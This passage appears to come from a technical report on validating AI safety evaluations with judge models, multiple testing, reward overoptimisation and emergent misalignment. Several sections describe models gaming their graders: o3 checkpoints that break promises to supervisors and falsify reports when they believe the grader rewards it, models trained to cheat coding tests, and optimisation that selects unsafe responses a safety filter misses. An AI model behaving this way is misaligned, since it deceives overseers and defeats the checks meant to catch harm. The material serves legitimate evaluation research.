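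The gain is small because the uncertainty about the judge's errors is nearly as large as the uncertainty about the harm. The human-only estimate depends on eight harmful responses in 200, and the correction depends on six disagreements. Grading a million responses instead of 10,000 would reduce the standard error only from 1.24 to 1.23 points.

A better estimator gives the judge less weight when it is less reliable. The best weight is the covariance between the human and judge labels, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge's labels, where n and N are the sizes of the small and large samples. Here it is 0.63 and lowers the standard error to 1.15 points. Dorner and colleagues prove that with binary labels, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box and samples at random can do better. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the saving in human labels is at most a factor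 of

1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge labels. In the example ρ² is 0.32, so the judge can never be worth more than 46% extra labels.

They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, so the judge can at best double the value of the human labels. More generally, if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε at most 1, that factor is at most 2/ε. In their experiments on general knowledge questions and chat comparisons, factors above two appeared only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

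In safety testing, the model's "mistakes" are its harmful responses. If the harm rate is 0.1%, a judge must be wrong on fewer than one response in 1,000 to give more than a twofold saving, and on at most one in 5,000 to give a tenfold saving. The usual measure of a judge's quality, how often it agrees with people, obscures this difficulty. The judge in the example agrees 97% of the time, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree 96% of the time and provide no information.

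The method can also fail without warning when harm is rare. Suppose the true harm rate is 0.3%, and the judge catches a third of harmful responses and makes no other errors. It flags 0.1% of 10,000 responses. There is a 67% chance that 200 human labels include none of the misses, in which case the measured correction and its measured variance are both exactly zero. The estimate is then 0.1% with a standard error of 0.03 points, so the candidate would pass a limit of 0.2%. A valid upper bound would apply the 3/n rule to the missed harm, which adds 1.5 points.

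Dorner and colleagues warn that a judge's bias can differ widely between models. Developers therefore can't safely use human labels for one candidate's responses to correct the judge's verdicts on the next, and each candidate needs its own human labels.

### Tests based on the judge's error rates

An alternative is to model the judge's errors explicitly. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, start from the share of harmful responses that the judge catches (TPR) and the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags (FPR). A model whose harm rate is exactly at the limit d would have a flagged share of

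FPR + (TPR − FPR)·d.

The test accepts a candidate only if the judge flags clearly fewer responses than that. The required gap allows for sampling error in the flagged share and in the judge's true and false positive rates.

In the example, the judge caught four of eight harmful responses and wrongly flagged two of 192 harmless ones. If the limit on harmful responses is 5%, the judge would flag 3.5% of responses from a model at the limit. With an allowance for error at the 5% significance level, the candidate passes only if the judge flags less than 1.6% of its responses, which corresponds to a true harm rate of about 1.2%. On the 200 human labels alone, a candidate would pass with up to four harmful responses, or 2%, so using the judge makes the test harder to pass without making it safer.

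Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which a judge helps. At a harm rate of 4% and a limit of 5%, a judge that catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would meet it. But at a limit of 0.1%, with a judge that catches 86% and wrongly flags 1%, a model at the limit has only 0.085 percentage points more of its responses flagged than a perfectly safe model. Measuring that 1% rate precisely enough to detect the difference takes about 37,000 human labels, and even then a perfectly safe candidate would pass only half the time. Ignoring the judge would take far fewer labels, since 3,000 human judgments are enough if they all find the responses harmless.

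Feng and colleagues confirmed on comment moderation and Safe RLHF data that, when the judge is reliable, their test rejects fewer acceptable models than a test using human labels alone. Prediction-powered tests usually did even better, and the main advantage of modelling the judge's error rates is seeing how it fails. The theorem behind what the paper calls a finite-sample guarantee on false acceptances includes error terms that become small only with many labelled harmful responses, and the example has eight. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be imprecise for rare failures.

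*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harm rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to plausible ranges. If the judge caught four of eight harmful responses, the default range for its TPR would be about 32% to 68%. The restriction reduced the mean squared error by up to 9%, or up to about 30% when responses were also grouped by the judge's confidence, but it introduces some bias. If the judge's true TPR were only 20%, the restriction would pull the estimated harm rate down, making a false acceptance more likely. That bias may be acceptable when tracking progress during development, but it is hard to justify in a final test.

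### Choosing which responses people label

Instead of labelling a random sample of all responses, people could label more of the responses that the judge flags. In the example, two thirds of the flagged responses are harmful, compared with about 2% of the unflagged ones. If people label a random sample from each group, the developer can estimate the overall harm rate by weighting each group's rate by its size. The best division of 200 labels is 19 for flagged responses and 181 for the rest.

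| Use of the 200 human labels | Standard error (points) | Equivalent number of labels without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.39 | 200 |
| Judge corrected at full weight | 1.24 | 250 |
| Judge corrected at the best weight | 1.15 | 290 |
| Separate samples from flagged and unflagged | 1.08 | 330 |

Most of the labels still go to responses that were not flagged as harmful, because these make up 97% of the total and each harmful one found among them implies many others.

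Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, calculate how much to spend on people and how much on the judge. Let e be the judge's average squared error and V the variance of the human labels. For a random sample, the best share of responses for people to label is

√((judge's price / human price) × e/(V − e)).

At $0.01 per verdict and $5 per human label, with e = 0.03 and V = 0.0384, this gives 8.5%. A budget of $1,000 would pay for about 2,300 judge verdicts and 195 human labels, for a standard error of 1.25 points. If e is close to V or above it, the formula no longer applies and the developer should not use the judge. With binary labels and rare harm, V is almost equal to the harm rate, so a judge whose error rate exceeds the model's harm rate is not worth using under this scheme, even at $0.01 per verdict.

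The probability of sending a response to the expensive rater can also vary between responses. Angelopoulos and colleagues make it proportional to the judge's expected root-mean-square error on the response. They then divide each correction to the judge's ratings by that probability to keep the estimate unbiased. On a comparison of two chatbots, this achieved the same error as the expensive ratings alone for about 40% of the cost. The expensive ratings came from a larger model rather than from people, and the settings came from earlier comparisons of other models. The advantage was smaller when they learned the settings from the first 200 labels.

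*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to several judges. The method relies mainly on cheap judges when the budget is small and adds better ones as the budget grows. In one arrangement, people correct a strong judge on a few responses, and the strong judge corrects a weak one on many more.

Focusing human review on cases where a judge is uncertain is risky when the judge is confidently wrong. A response that the judge gives a 0.1% chance of being harmful is about 16 times less likely to reach a person than one it gives a 50% chance. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), human annotators found ten harmful responses that a safety judge had confidently passed. Two stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught only one of the ten, although GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of nine harmful responses that the first judge was unsure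 about. A developer who sent only the unsure cases to people or to a better judge would have missed almost all the confident errors.

Every response therefore needs some chance of human review. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for ranking models by human preference. If the judge is imperfect, some random human sampling has to continue no matter how much data has accumulated. But a very low chance of review makes the estimate unstable. If a response with a 1% chance of review is found to be a miss, it counts as 100 misses, which raises the estimated harm rate across 10,000 responses by one percentage point.

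*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared these techniques on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence. Most of the benefit came from sorting responses into ten groups by judge score, having people label the same proportion of each group and averaging the human labels. Even the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27%.

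Giving more labels to the groups where the judge seemed unsure had mixed results. Across the 19 systems, the effect on squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge gave one group scores of nearly 1, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to five, although people rejected 23% of its answers.

Learning the allocation from a first batch of human labels did better on the 19 systems, but when Liu and colleagues reused that batch in the final estimate, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. For an acceptance decision, this loss of coverage matters more than the average error, because the candidate passes or fails on the interval's upper bound. The tests did not involve rare harms, where nearly all responses would have low scores and grouping by score would probably help less.

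### Testing candidate after candidate

A test that passes an unsafe candidate 5% of the time is much weaker when the developer can keep submitting new candidates. If 20 unsafe candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the permitted tolerance. Releasing any candidate that passed a 5% test led to a harmful release in 97.5% of simulations.

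A 5% test accepts an unsafe candidate at most 5% of the time, but more than 5% of the candidates it accepts can be unsafe. Suppose a developer tests 100 candidates against a limit of 0.1% and accepts each one only if it has no failures in 3,000 judgments. Ninety are just over the limit, and ten have a harm rate of 0.05%. On average, 4.5 of the unsafe candidates and 2.2 of the safe ones pass, so two thirds of the accepted models are unsafe.

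The remedy that requires the fewest full tests is to choose one candidate before testing. The developer compares all the candidates on separate development data, using judge models if necessary, and runs the full test only on the chosen one. That test keeps its 5% error rate no matter how long the search was. The developer can also fix an order in advance, test each candidate in turn at the 5% level, and stop at the first failure. If all the candidates are unsafe, a false acceptance can then happen only if the first one passes.

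If several candidates need full tests, the developer can divide the 5% allowed chance of a false acceptance by the number of candidates. In the simulation, this reduced harmful releases from 97.5% to 3.0%. With 20 candidates, each test may have only a 0.25% chance of a false acceptance. For a harm rate limit of 0.1%, each test then needs 6,000 clean judgments instead of 3,000. The stricter test also rejects more good models. A candidate with a harm rate of 0.01% passes 55% of the time instead of 74%.

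New test prompts would reveal whether a candidate has only learned to refuse the prompts it failed before. Suppose a candidate gives four harmful responses to 3,000 test prompts, and the developer trains it to refuse those four requests. It may now pass the same test with no failures, although its harm rate on other prompts has hardly changed. Using new prompts doesn't correct for the number of attempts, however, because the 64% in the example above already assumes independent tests.

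New human-rated tests are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse test data. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) lists several, including mechanisms that add noise to the answers, leaderboards that update a score only after a significant improvement, and sealed audits. All of them restrict what the developer learns from the test. In the simplest case, an outside tester keeps the prompts secret and reports only "pass" or "fail", and the developer stops at the first pass. After three failures, the developer has learned only that all three candidates failed. The fourth candidate is therefore the one the developer would have built after any three failures, so dividing the 5% by the planned number of attempts is enough even if the prompts never change.

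A developer wants to see the failures from an acceptance test because they are the best data for correcting the surrogate. Once the developer has examined responses for this purpose, their prompts belong with the training data, and the next acceptance test needs new ones. Feng and colleagues recommend choosing the judge on separate data too, since picking the judge that gives the most favourable result is another form of repeated testing.

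A developer who updates a model for years can't say in advance how many tests there will be. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), which concerns robots, spreads a total error budget over an endless series. Test number j receives a share of 1/(j(j + 1)), and these shares add up to 1. With a total budget of 5% and a limit of 0.1%, the requirements grow slowly:

| Test number | Permitted chance of false acceptance | Clean judgments needed |
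|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 3,700 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 4,800 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 7,700 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 12,200 |

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses a similar schedule for model updates and proves that the amount of data each test needs grows only with the logarithm of the test's position in the sequence, even if each candidate depends on all the earlier results. The robot method also saves data after a rejection by first testing the next candidate on the existing data, within the same error budget. It collects more only if that candidate fails too.

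The error rate also rises above 5% if the developer checks a single test after every batch and stops as soon as the results look good enough. A *sequential test* accounts for these repeated checks. For a limit of 0.1%, one version uses a running score that starts at 1. Each harmless response multiplies the score by 0.9999/0.999, and each harmful one divides it by 10. If the true harm rate is 0.1% or more, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The developer can therefore check the score after every judgment and accept the candidate when it reaches 20. This takes about 3,300 judgments if every response is harmless, or 5,900 if one is harmful. A fixed test needs 3,000 or 4,750, but only if the developer has decided beforehand how many failures to allow.

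Separate limits for different kinds of harm need no correction for multiple testing if the candidate has to meet all of them. An unsafe candidate exceeds at least one limit, and the test for that limit passes it at most 5% of the time. However, requiring a candidate to pass every test can lead to needless rejections. If there are ten categories and each test requires 3,000 judgments with no harm found, a candidate with a harm rate of 0.01% in every category would pass all ten tests only 5% of the time.

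*Pay Only for Disagreement* warns that repeated approvals within a tolerance can let quality drift downward. This can happen even when the test's error rates are correct, if the test compares each candidate only with its predecessor. For example, if each update is allowed to raise the harm rate by 0.02 percentage points, ten approved updates can take a model from 0.05% to 0.25% without any false acceptances. The developer can prevent this by also testing every candidate against the fixed limit.

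## How optimisation exploits errors in the safety surrogate

Training against a surrogate steers the model towards responses that the surrogate wrongly scores as safe. A surrogate can therefore be accurate on a random sample of responses and still score wrongly the ones that training makes more likely. This error is more persistent than the one from picking the best of 50 test results, which favours a lucky measurement. A test on new prompts corrects for that luck, but the surrogate tends to repeat its error on new prompts.

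### Errors in selected responses

Suppose a learned score is the true quality of a response plus an independent error that averages to zero, and both follow bell curves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that a response scoring x points above average is then, on average, better than average by

x · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

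If the error in the score has a quarter of the variance of the quality, a response that scores 5 points above the mean is, on average, only 4 points better. Harder selection widens the gap between score and quality, but quality still rises.

Quality can fall if the errors have a heavier tail than a bell curve, so that the most extreme scores are mostly errors. It can also fall if optimisation reaches responses unlike any in the surrogate's training data. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better within the training data, so the reward model learns to score them higher. Optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. A cost model could similarly learn to treat polite refusals as a sign of safety, and then miss responses like those in the Safe RLHF experiments that refused but gave the harmful information anyway.

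### The overoptimisation curve

To measure this effect without paying for huge numbers of human labels, Gao and colleagues let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller reward models. They then optimised language models against the small reward models and scored the results with the gold one. The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

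- d(α − βd) for *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score;
- d(α − β·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. A developer who watches only the learned score can't detect the peak, because the learned score is still rising when the gold score starts to fall.

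Methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

A KL penalty did not help much either. In the 2022 experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Fresh labels should help more. If the developer divides the same total distance into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, their formula predicts a gain of β·d·ln k, assuming that the constants stay the same and the distances add up. Three rounds, as in Safe RLHF, would gain about 1.1·β·d. But the survey *Reward Hacking in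 the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that models and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots.

How far a developer can usefully move also depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M human comparisons and a KL limit of K nats, they prove that the true gain is at most

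σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more divergence cannot raise the bound. Each further nat of useful divergence takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons. At $5 each, 300,000 comparisons cost $1.5 million, and one more nat would bring the bill to about $4.1 million. Moving further without those labels weakens the KL guarantee on the harm rate and may gain nothing in return.

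Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gold score grew roughly with √(ln M), as predicted. For the smallest reward model, growth in proportion to ln M fitted almost as well. They used a gold model instead of human labels, and selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, so the law still needs testing with human labels and trained policies. It also covers only a single reward, whereas constrained fine-tuning has a second learned score that decides which responses are allowed.

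### False acceptances and their amplification

In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study best-of-N sampling when both the reward and safety scores are imperfect. Their procedure samples N responses, discards those that a safety filter rejects and returns the remaining one with the highest learned reward. They call it *safety hacking* when the returned response passes the filter but is unsafe.

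Exploiting the surrogate takes two errors. First, the filter lets some unsafe responses into the surrogate-feasible set, which is called *contamination*. Then the reward model ranks one of them above every safe response. If an unsafe response ranks first more often as N grows, the search *amplifies* the contamination.

The outcome depends on the highest rewards in each group. For a reward level t, let a(t) be the probability that a single sampled response is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let b(t) be the same probability for an unsafe response that passes. The returned response is certainly unsafe if no safe one scores above t and at least one unsafe one does, so the probability of safety hacking is at least

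(1 − a(t))ᴺ − (1 − a(t) − b(t))ᴺ.

Suppose 1% of all samples are unsafe responses that pass the filter and score above every possible safe response. A search that picks the highest-scoring sample that passes the filter will return an unsafe response whenever it draws at least one of these. This happens at least 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% with 500.

Unsafe selection becomes certain in the limit if some reward level t, which may rise with N, satisfies two conditions:

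- N·a(t) → 0, so the expected number of safe responses above the level vanishes.
- N·b(t) → ∞, so the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit.

The unsafe group can be very small and still meet these conditions. If the reward errors in both groups are normally distributed and the true rewards are bounded, the conditions hold whenever the errors are more widely spread among the unsafe responses.

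High average accuracy therefore gives little protection. Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which a fraction ε of responses are unsafe but pass, and the average errors of both learned scores shrink towards zero as ε does. If the reward model scores the unsafe responses slightly higher than the others, a search over 3/ε samples still returns one 95% of the time. For ε = 0.1%, that is 3,000 samples. The 3/n rule applies in reverse here, since a sample large enough to reveal a failure in a full test is also large enough for a search to find and select it.

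A toy simulation shows the amplification. Of the sampled responses, 39% are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe but pass, and the other 60% are correctly rejected. The true reward is 0.8 for the safe responses that pass and 0.2 for the unsafe ones. The errors in the learned reward have a standard deviation of 0.2 for the safe group and 1.0 for the unsafe group.

With one sample, 2.3% of the responses that pass are unsafe. With 8,192 samples, the search returns an unsafe response 99.96% of the time, and the average true reward falls from about 0.79 to 0.20. These samples include about 3,200 safe candidates and only about 80 unsafe ones, but the highest-scoring unsafe candidate typically scores around 2.6, compared with around 1.5 for the highest-scoring safe one.

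Wachi and colleagues ran two controls. When they gave both groups the same error of 0.2, unsafe selection fell to zero by 32 samples. When they removed the unsafe responses that pass, unsafe selection was zero throughout. More searching does harm here only when contamination and a heavy unsafe tail are both present.

### Two reward models, opposite results

In the language-model experiment, Wachi and colleagues generated 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard and used a separate classifier to determine which were really unsafe. They ranked the responses first with Beaver, the reward model from Safe RLHF, and then with another reward model, Skywork, leaving everything else unchanged.

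| | One sample | 256 samples, Beaver | 256 samples, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses returned | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| No safe response had passed | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe response outranked the safe ones | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |

The last two rows add up to the first, apart from rounding. With more samples, a safe alternative was almost always available, so the rise with Beaver came from its ranking. One possible reason is that Dai and colleagues trained this reward model on helpfulness alone and left harm to the cost model. A thorough answer to a dangerous request may then earn a high reward, and only the safety score can rule it out. Separating the two scores makes the raters' task clearer but makes false acceptances by the safety score more serious.

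With a different filter (ShieldGemma) and the Beaver ranking, the unsafe share rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. Both increases are far smaller than the one in the toy example. The classifier that labels outputs unsafe also makes errors, so these percentages are estimates rather than human-judged harm rates. Skywork's better result covers only searches of up to 256 samples, and larger searches may not be safe.

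A developer can look for a dangerous tail by having people label the highest-reward responses that pass the surrogate. The developer also needs labels for a random sample of passing responses to measure contamination, the overall harm rate among them. The random sample alone is not enough, because it contains few of the responses that optimisation will favour.

This experiment only selects among the outputs of a fixed model. Reinforcement learning, like selection, makes high-reward responses more likely, so the same two errors can combine. It can also change the contamination itself by producing responses that the starting model would almost never have given.

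### How far a nearby policy can amplify contamination

Wachi and colleagues also prove a limit on amplification that applies to trained models, as long as all their responses pass the filter. The comparison is with the *surrogate-feasible reference distribution*, which consists of the starting model's responses after the filter has removed those it rejects. Let w be the ratio of a response's new probability to its probability in this distribution. The average of w over the reference distribution is 1, and its variance is the *chi-squared divergence*, χ². If a share κ of the reference distribution is unsafe, the new unsafe share u satisfies

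|u − κ| ≤ √(χ²·κ(1 − κ)).

The proof uses the fact that a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The change in the unsafe share equals the covariance between w and a variable that is 1 for unsafe responses and 0 for safe ones, and their standard deviations are √χ² and √(κ(1 − κ)).

With 2% initial contamination and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the unsafe share can reach 0.02 + √(1 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 0.16. A policy reaches this value by making every unsafe response eight times as likely and every safe one about 14% less likely.

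| Chi-squared divergence | Highest unsafe share from 2% | Highest unsafe share from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 3.4% | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 6.4% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 16% | 3.3% |

The first row shows that even without any fine-tuning, the model gives every unsafe response that the filter admitted. Limiting the update therefore can't reduce the share of these responses. That requires a better filter or a safer starting model.

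A divergence of 1 is also easy to exceed. Returning the best of four passing responses gives a divergence of about 1.3, and returning the best of 256 gives about 127. At 127, the bound allows an unsafe share that starts at 0.1% to rise to up to 36%. If the share starts at 2%, the bound is above 100% and provides no limit. To keep a share that starts at 0.05% within a limit of 0.1%, a developer would have to cap the divergence at about 0.0005. The divergence is difficult to estimate too, because a few rare responses with very large ratios can account for most of it and may be missing from a sample.

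Wachi and colleagues tested a selection rule that enforces such a cap by choosing randomly among the passing responses, favouring those with higher rewards. In the toy example, one setting kept the rate of unsafe selections between 1.5% and 2.4% for every number of samples. But with Skywork, the capped rule returned more unsafe responses than plain selection (8.7% against 6.8%). Skywork tended to rank safe responses higher, and the cap also limited that benefit.

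### Training against a safety judge

*Jev-as-a-Reward* trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and based the reward for responses to harmful prompts on the probability of harm reported by Jev, a commercial safety judge. Two other judges, not used in the reward, also scored the responses. The study tracked *passed harm*, the share of responses to harmful prompts that Jev confidently passed but one of the other two judges classified as harmful.

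| Reward on harmful prompts | Change in passed harm during training |
|---|---|
| Jev's probability | Fell in all 11 runs, in the main one from 1.48% to 0.54% |
| Jev's verdict, rounded to safe or unsafe | Rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points in two runs |
| WildGuard's probability | Flat by one reference judge; by the other, rose in both runs, in one from 0.95% to 2.01% |

With Jev's probability as the reward, training reduced both the harm that Jev could detect and the harm that it missed, but the missed harm usually fell more slowly and so made up a larger share of what remained. A correction based on the share of harm that a judge caught before training will then be too optimistic. For example, if training lowers that share from 86% to 50%, 3,000 responses without a flag support an upper limit of 0.2% on the rate of harmful responses, rather than 0.12%.

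The runs with rounded verdicts used the same judge, so the difference in results came from the form of the reward. Rounding may have made training less stable. The algorithm learns from differences in reward among eight responses to the same prompt, and all eight received the same reward in 92% of groups with rounding, compared with 70% to 75% when the reward was a probability. The differences in the remaining groups were much larger, which produced stronger training signals. A public benchmark would not have revealed the problem, because the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to about 16.5% in the same runs.

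Most of the responses behind the increase with WildGuard began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. One reference judge rarely labelled these as unsafe, which is why the two disagreed. A second judge is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes. On a set of human-labelled responses, Jev confidently missed 30 harmful ones, and Llama Guard missed 15 of the same 30. If their errors had been independent, Llama Guard would have missed about three of them.

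Human labels indicate that the reference judges overstated the absolute amount of passed harm seven- to ninefold in two runs that used Jev's probability. Two annotators examined 200 responses from the end of these runs. Only 13.3% of the responses that Jev had passed and a reference judge had flagged were harmful by the final human label. The annotators agreed poorly with each other. They did not examine the runs with rounded verdicts or WildGuard, so the only evidence for the increases in those runs comes from the reference judges.

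### Models that learn what the grader rewards

In 2022 Gao and colleagues set aside the possibility of a model deliberately manipulating its reward model, because the models of the time were not capable enough. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a related tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They examined whether checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 do what they believe their *grader*, the automated process that scores their outputs, will reward, even when their developers want something else.

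Ordinary tests can't show whether a model follows its developers or its grader, because it behaves the same way whenever both favour the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs about them. They fine-tuned one copy on invented articles and memos stating that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught a second copy the reverse. Both copies then promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool and faced a task that they could complete only by using it.

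| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 points. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern, as did tests of harmless coding-style choices, averaged over 14 evaluations. In the coding-style tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. Its preferences among those three changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more responsive to every kind of document.

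The method also picked out models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one coding-style test, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b after that training, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. The method worked reliably only after many adjustments to the documents. In a validation test, it failed on three of four evaluations to identify a model trained to please users, perhaps because that training had been weak. The results don't establish how strongly a released model would favour its grader.

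In constrained fine-tuning, the safety surrogate is often also the grader. When a cost model supplies the penalty, the model being trained can score well either by avoiding harm or by avoiding whatever the cost model penalises. These behaviours differ only where the cost model is wrong, so its score can't distinguish them. The late checkpoint broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed honesty was rewarded, so a low rate of bad behaviour under a known grader is weak evidence of how the model behaves under a different one.

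Correcting the surrogate with new human labels may not solve this. Højmark and colleagues expect that training a grader-seeking model against its failures may only teach it what the grader now rewards in those situations. An earlier study of theirs gives this some support, since safety training generalised worse when the model was more aware of its graders. The chi-squared bound still applies to such a model, because it depends only on how far the distribution has moved, not why. But it has to start from an unsafe share that people have measured. If that share comes from the surrogate's own verdicts, the bound starts from zero and indicates no risk.

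In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, their summary of the study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers check for the tendency during training. The full set of coding-style comparisons took 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, so it too is best reserved for a few candidates. A single pair of copies, one for each belief about whether the grader rewards safe behaviour, would take much less compute. A large gap between them would be a reason to distrust the candidate's surrogate scores before running a full test.

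## Changes in use and behaviour that a fitted surrogate misses

A surrogate can fail even when training does not exploit its errors. The developer fits it to particular prompts in a particular setting, using a few thousand judgments, so it provides little evidence about harm that arises on other prompts, in another setting, or less than once in several thousand responses.

### Narrow training with broad effects

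In 2025 Jan Betley and others fine-tuned models on ordinary programming requests paired with code that contained hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, while models trained on matched control data did not. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe the experiment and reproduce the effect by training on risky financial advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on such advice raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

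Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky advice and sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Answers that scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence counted as misaligned. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply after the training, but StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, gave no strong signal. Rao and colleagues explain that emergent misalignment mainly changes how a model answers harmless questions and leaves its answers to harmful ones largely unchanged.

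A surrogate built from dangerous requests could therefore show no change. The model might be as likely as before to produce the stored refusals, and a cost model would never score the harmful answers, because nobody would have asked the harmless questions that elicit them. Asking such questions as well would address this. At $0.01 per verdict, scoring 400 answers twice costs $8 per checkpoint. If none is misaligned, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.75% on the rate of misaligned answers to those eight questions.

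Answers to other questions may be worse, because the effect is uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested fine-tuned models on up to 1,414 everyday questions and found that answers to some barely changed while answers to others were clearly harmful. The model's activations on a question before the narrow training explained 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores. A developer could use these activations to choose test questions, although at least half of the variation would remain unexplained.

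Filtering out bad advice may not prevent misalignment either. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on real chemistry answers from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some.

### Gradual or abrupt change

How well a surrogate can forecast emergent misalignment depends on how suddenly the misalignment appears. Edward Turner and others reported in 2025 that models learn the directions in weight space that cause it within a narrow window of training steps. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) treats this result as an established phase transition. Rao and colleagues found weaker evidence of a sudden change. The direction of the weight changes turned suddenly at around step 200 in their first round of training, but not in later rounds, and such turns did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

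Rao and colleagues also found that an apparently abrupt recovery was misleading. Training on forty examples of safe financial advice seemed to realign the model and even to protect it against further training on risky advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, renewed training on risky advice made the model misaligned again.

Zhang and colleagues found that in most of their runs, misalignment rose gradually, and roughly logarithmically, as the loss on the training data fell. Misalignment could still change suddenly over time, because the loss sometimes dropped quickly and then levelled off. A constraint model that uses the training loss as an input instead of the step number might therefore have a smoother curve to fit.

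If the change really is abrupt, early measurements reveal almost nothing about it. Suppose the harm rate at step t is

1% + 30% / (1 + e^(−(t − 200)/5)).

| Step | 100 | 150 | 175 | 200 | 225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 16% | 31% |

Full tests at steps 100 and 150 would both find about 1%, and a straight line through those results predicts 1% at step 225. Knowing the exact slope at step 150 would not help, because it predicts a rise of only 0.02 percentage points over the next 75 steps. A Gaussian process with a long length scale would also predict the wrong value, with too little uncertainty.

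Refitting after the jump creates the opposite error. A straight line between the results at steps 150 and 225 puts the harm rate at step 185 at 15%, when it is 2.4%, so the surrogate would reject usable checkpoints. If the harm rate rises only once, the developer can find the jump by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining interval. Four tests narrow 75 steps to about five. Together they cost $60,000 with human raters at 3,000 judgments per test, or $120 with a judge model.

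### From single responses to conversations and tools

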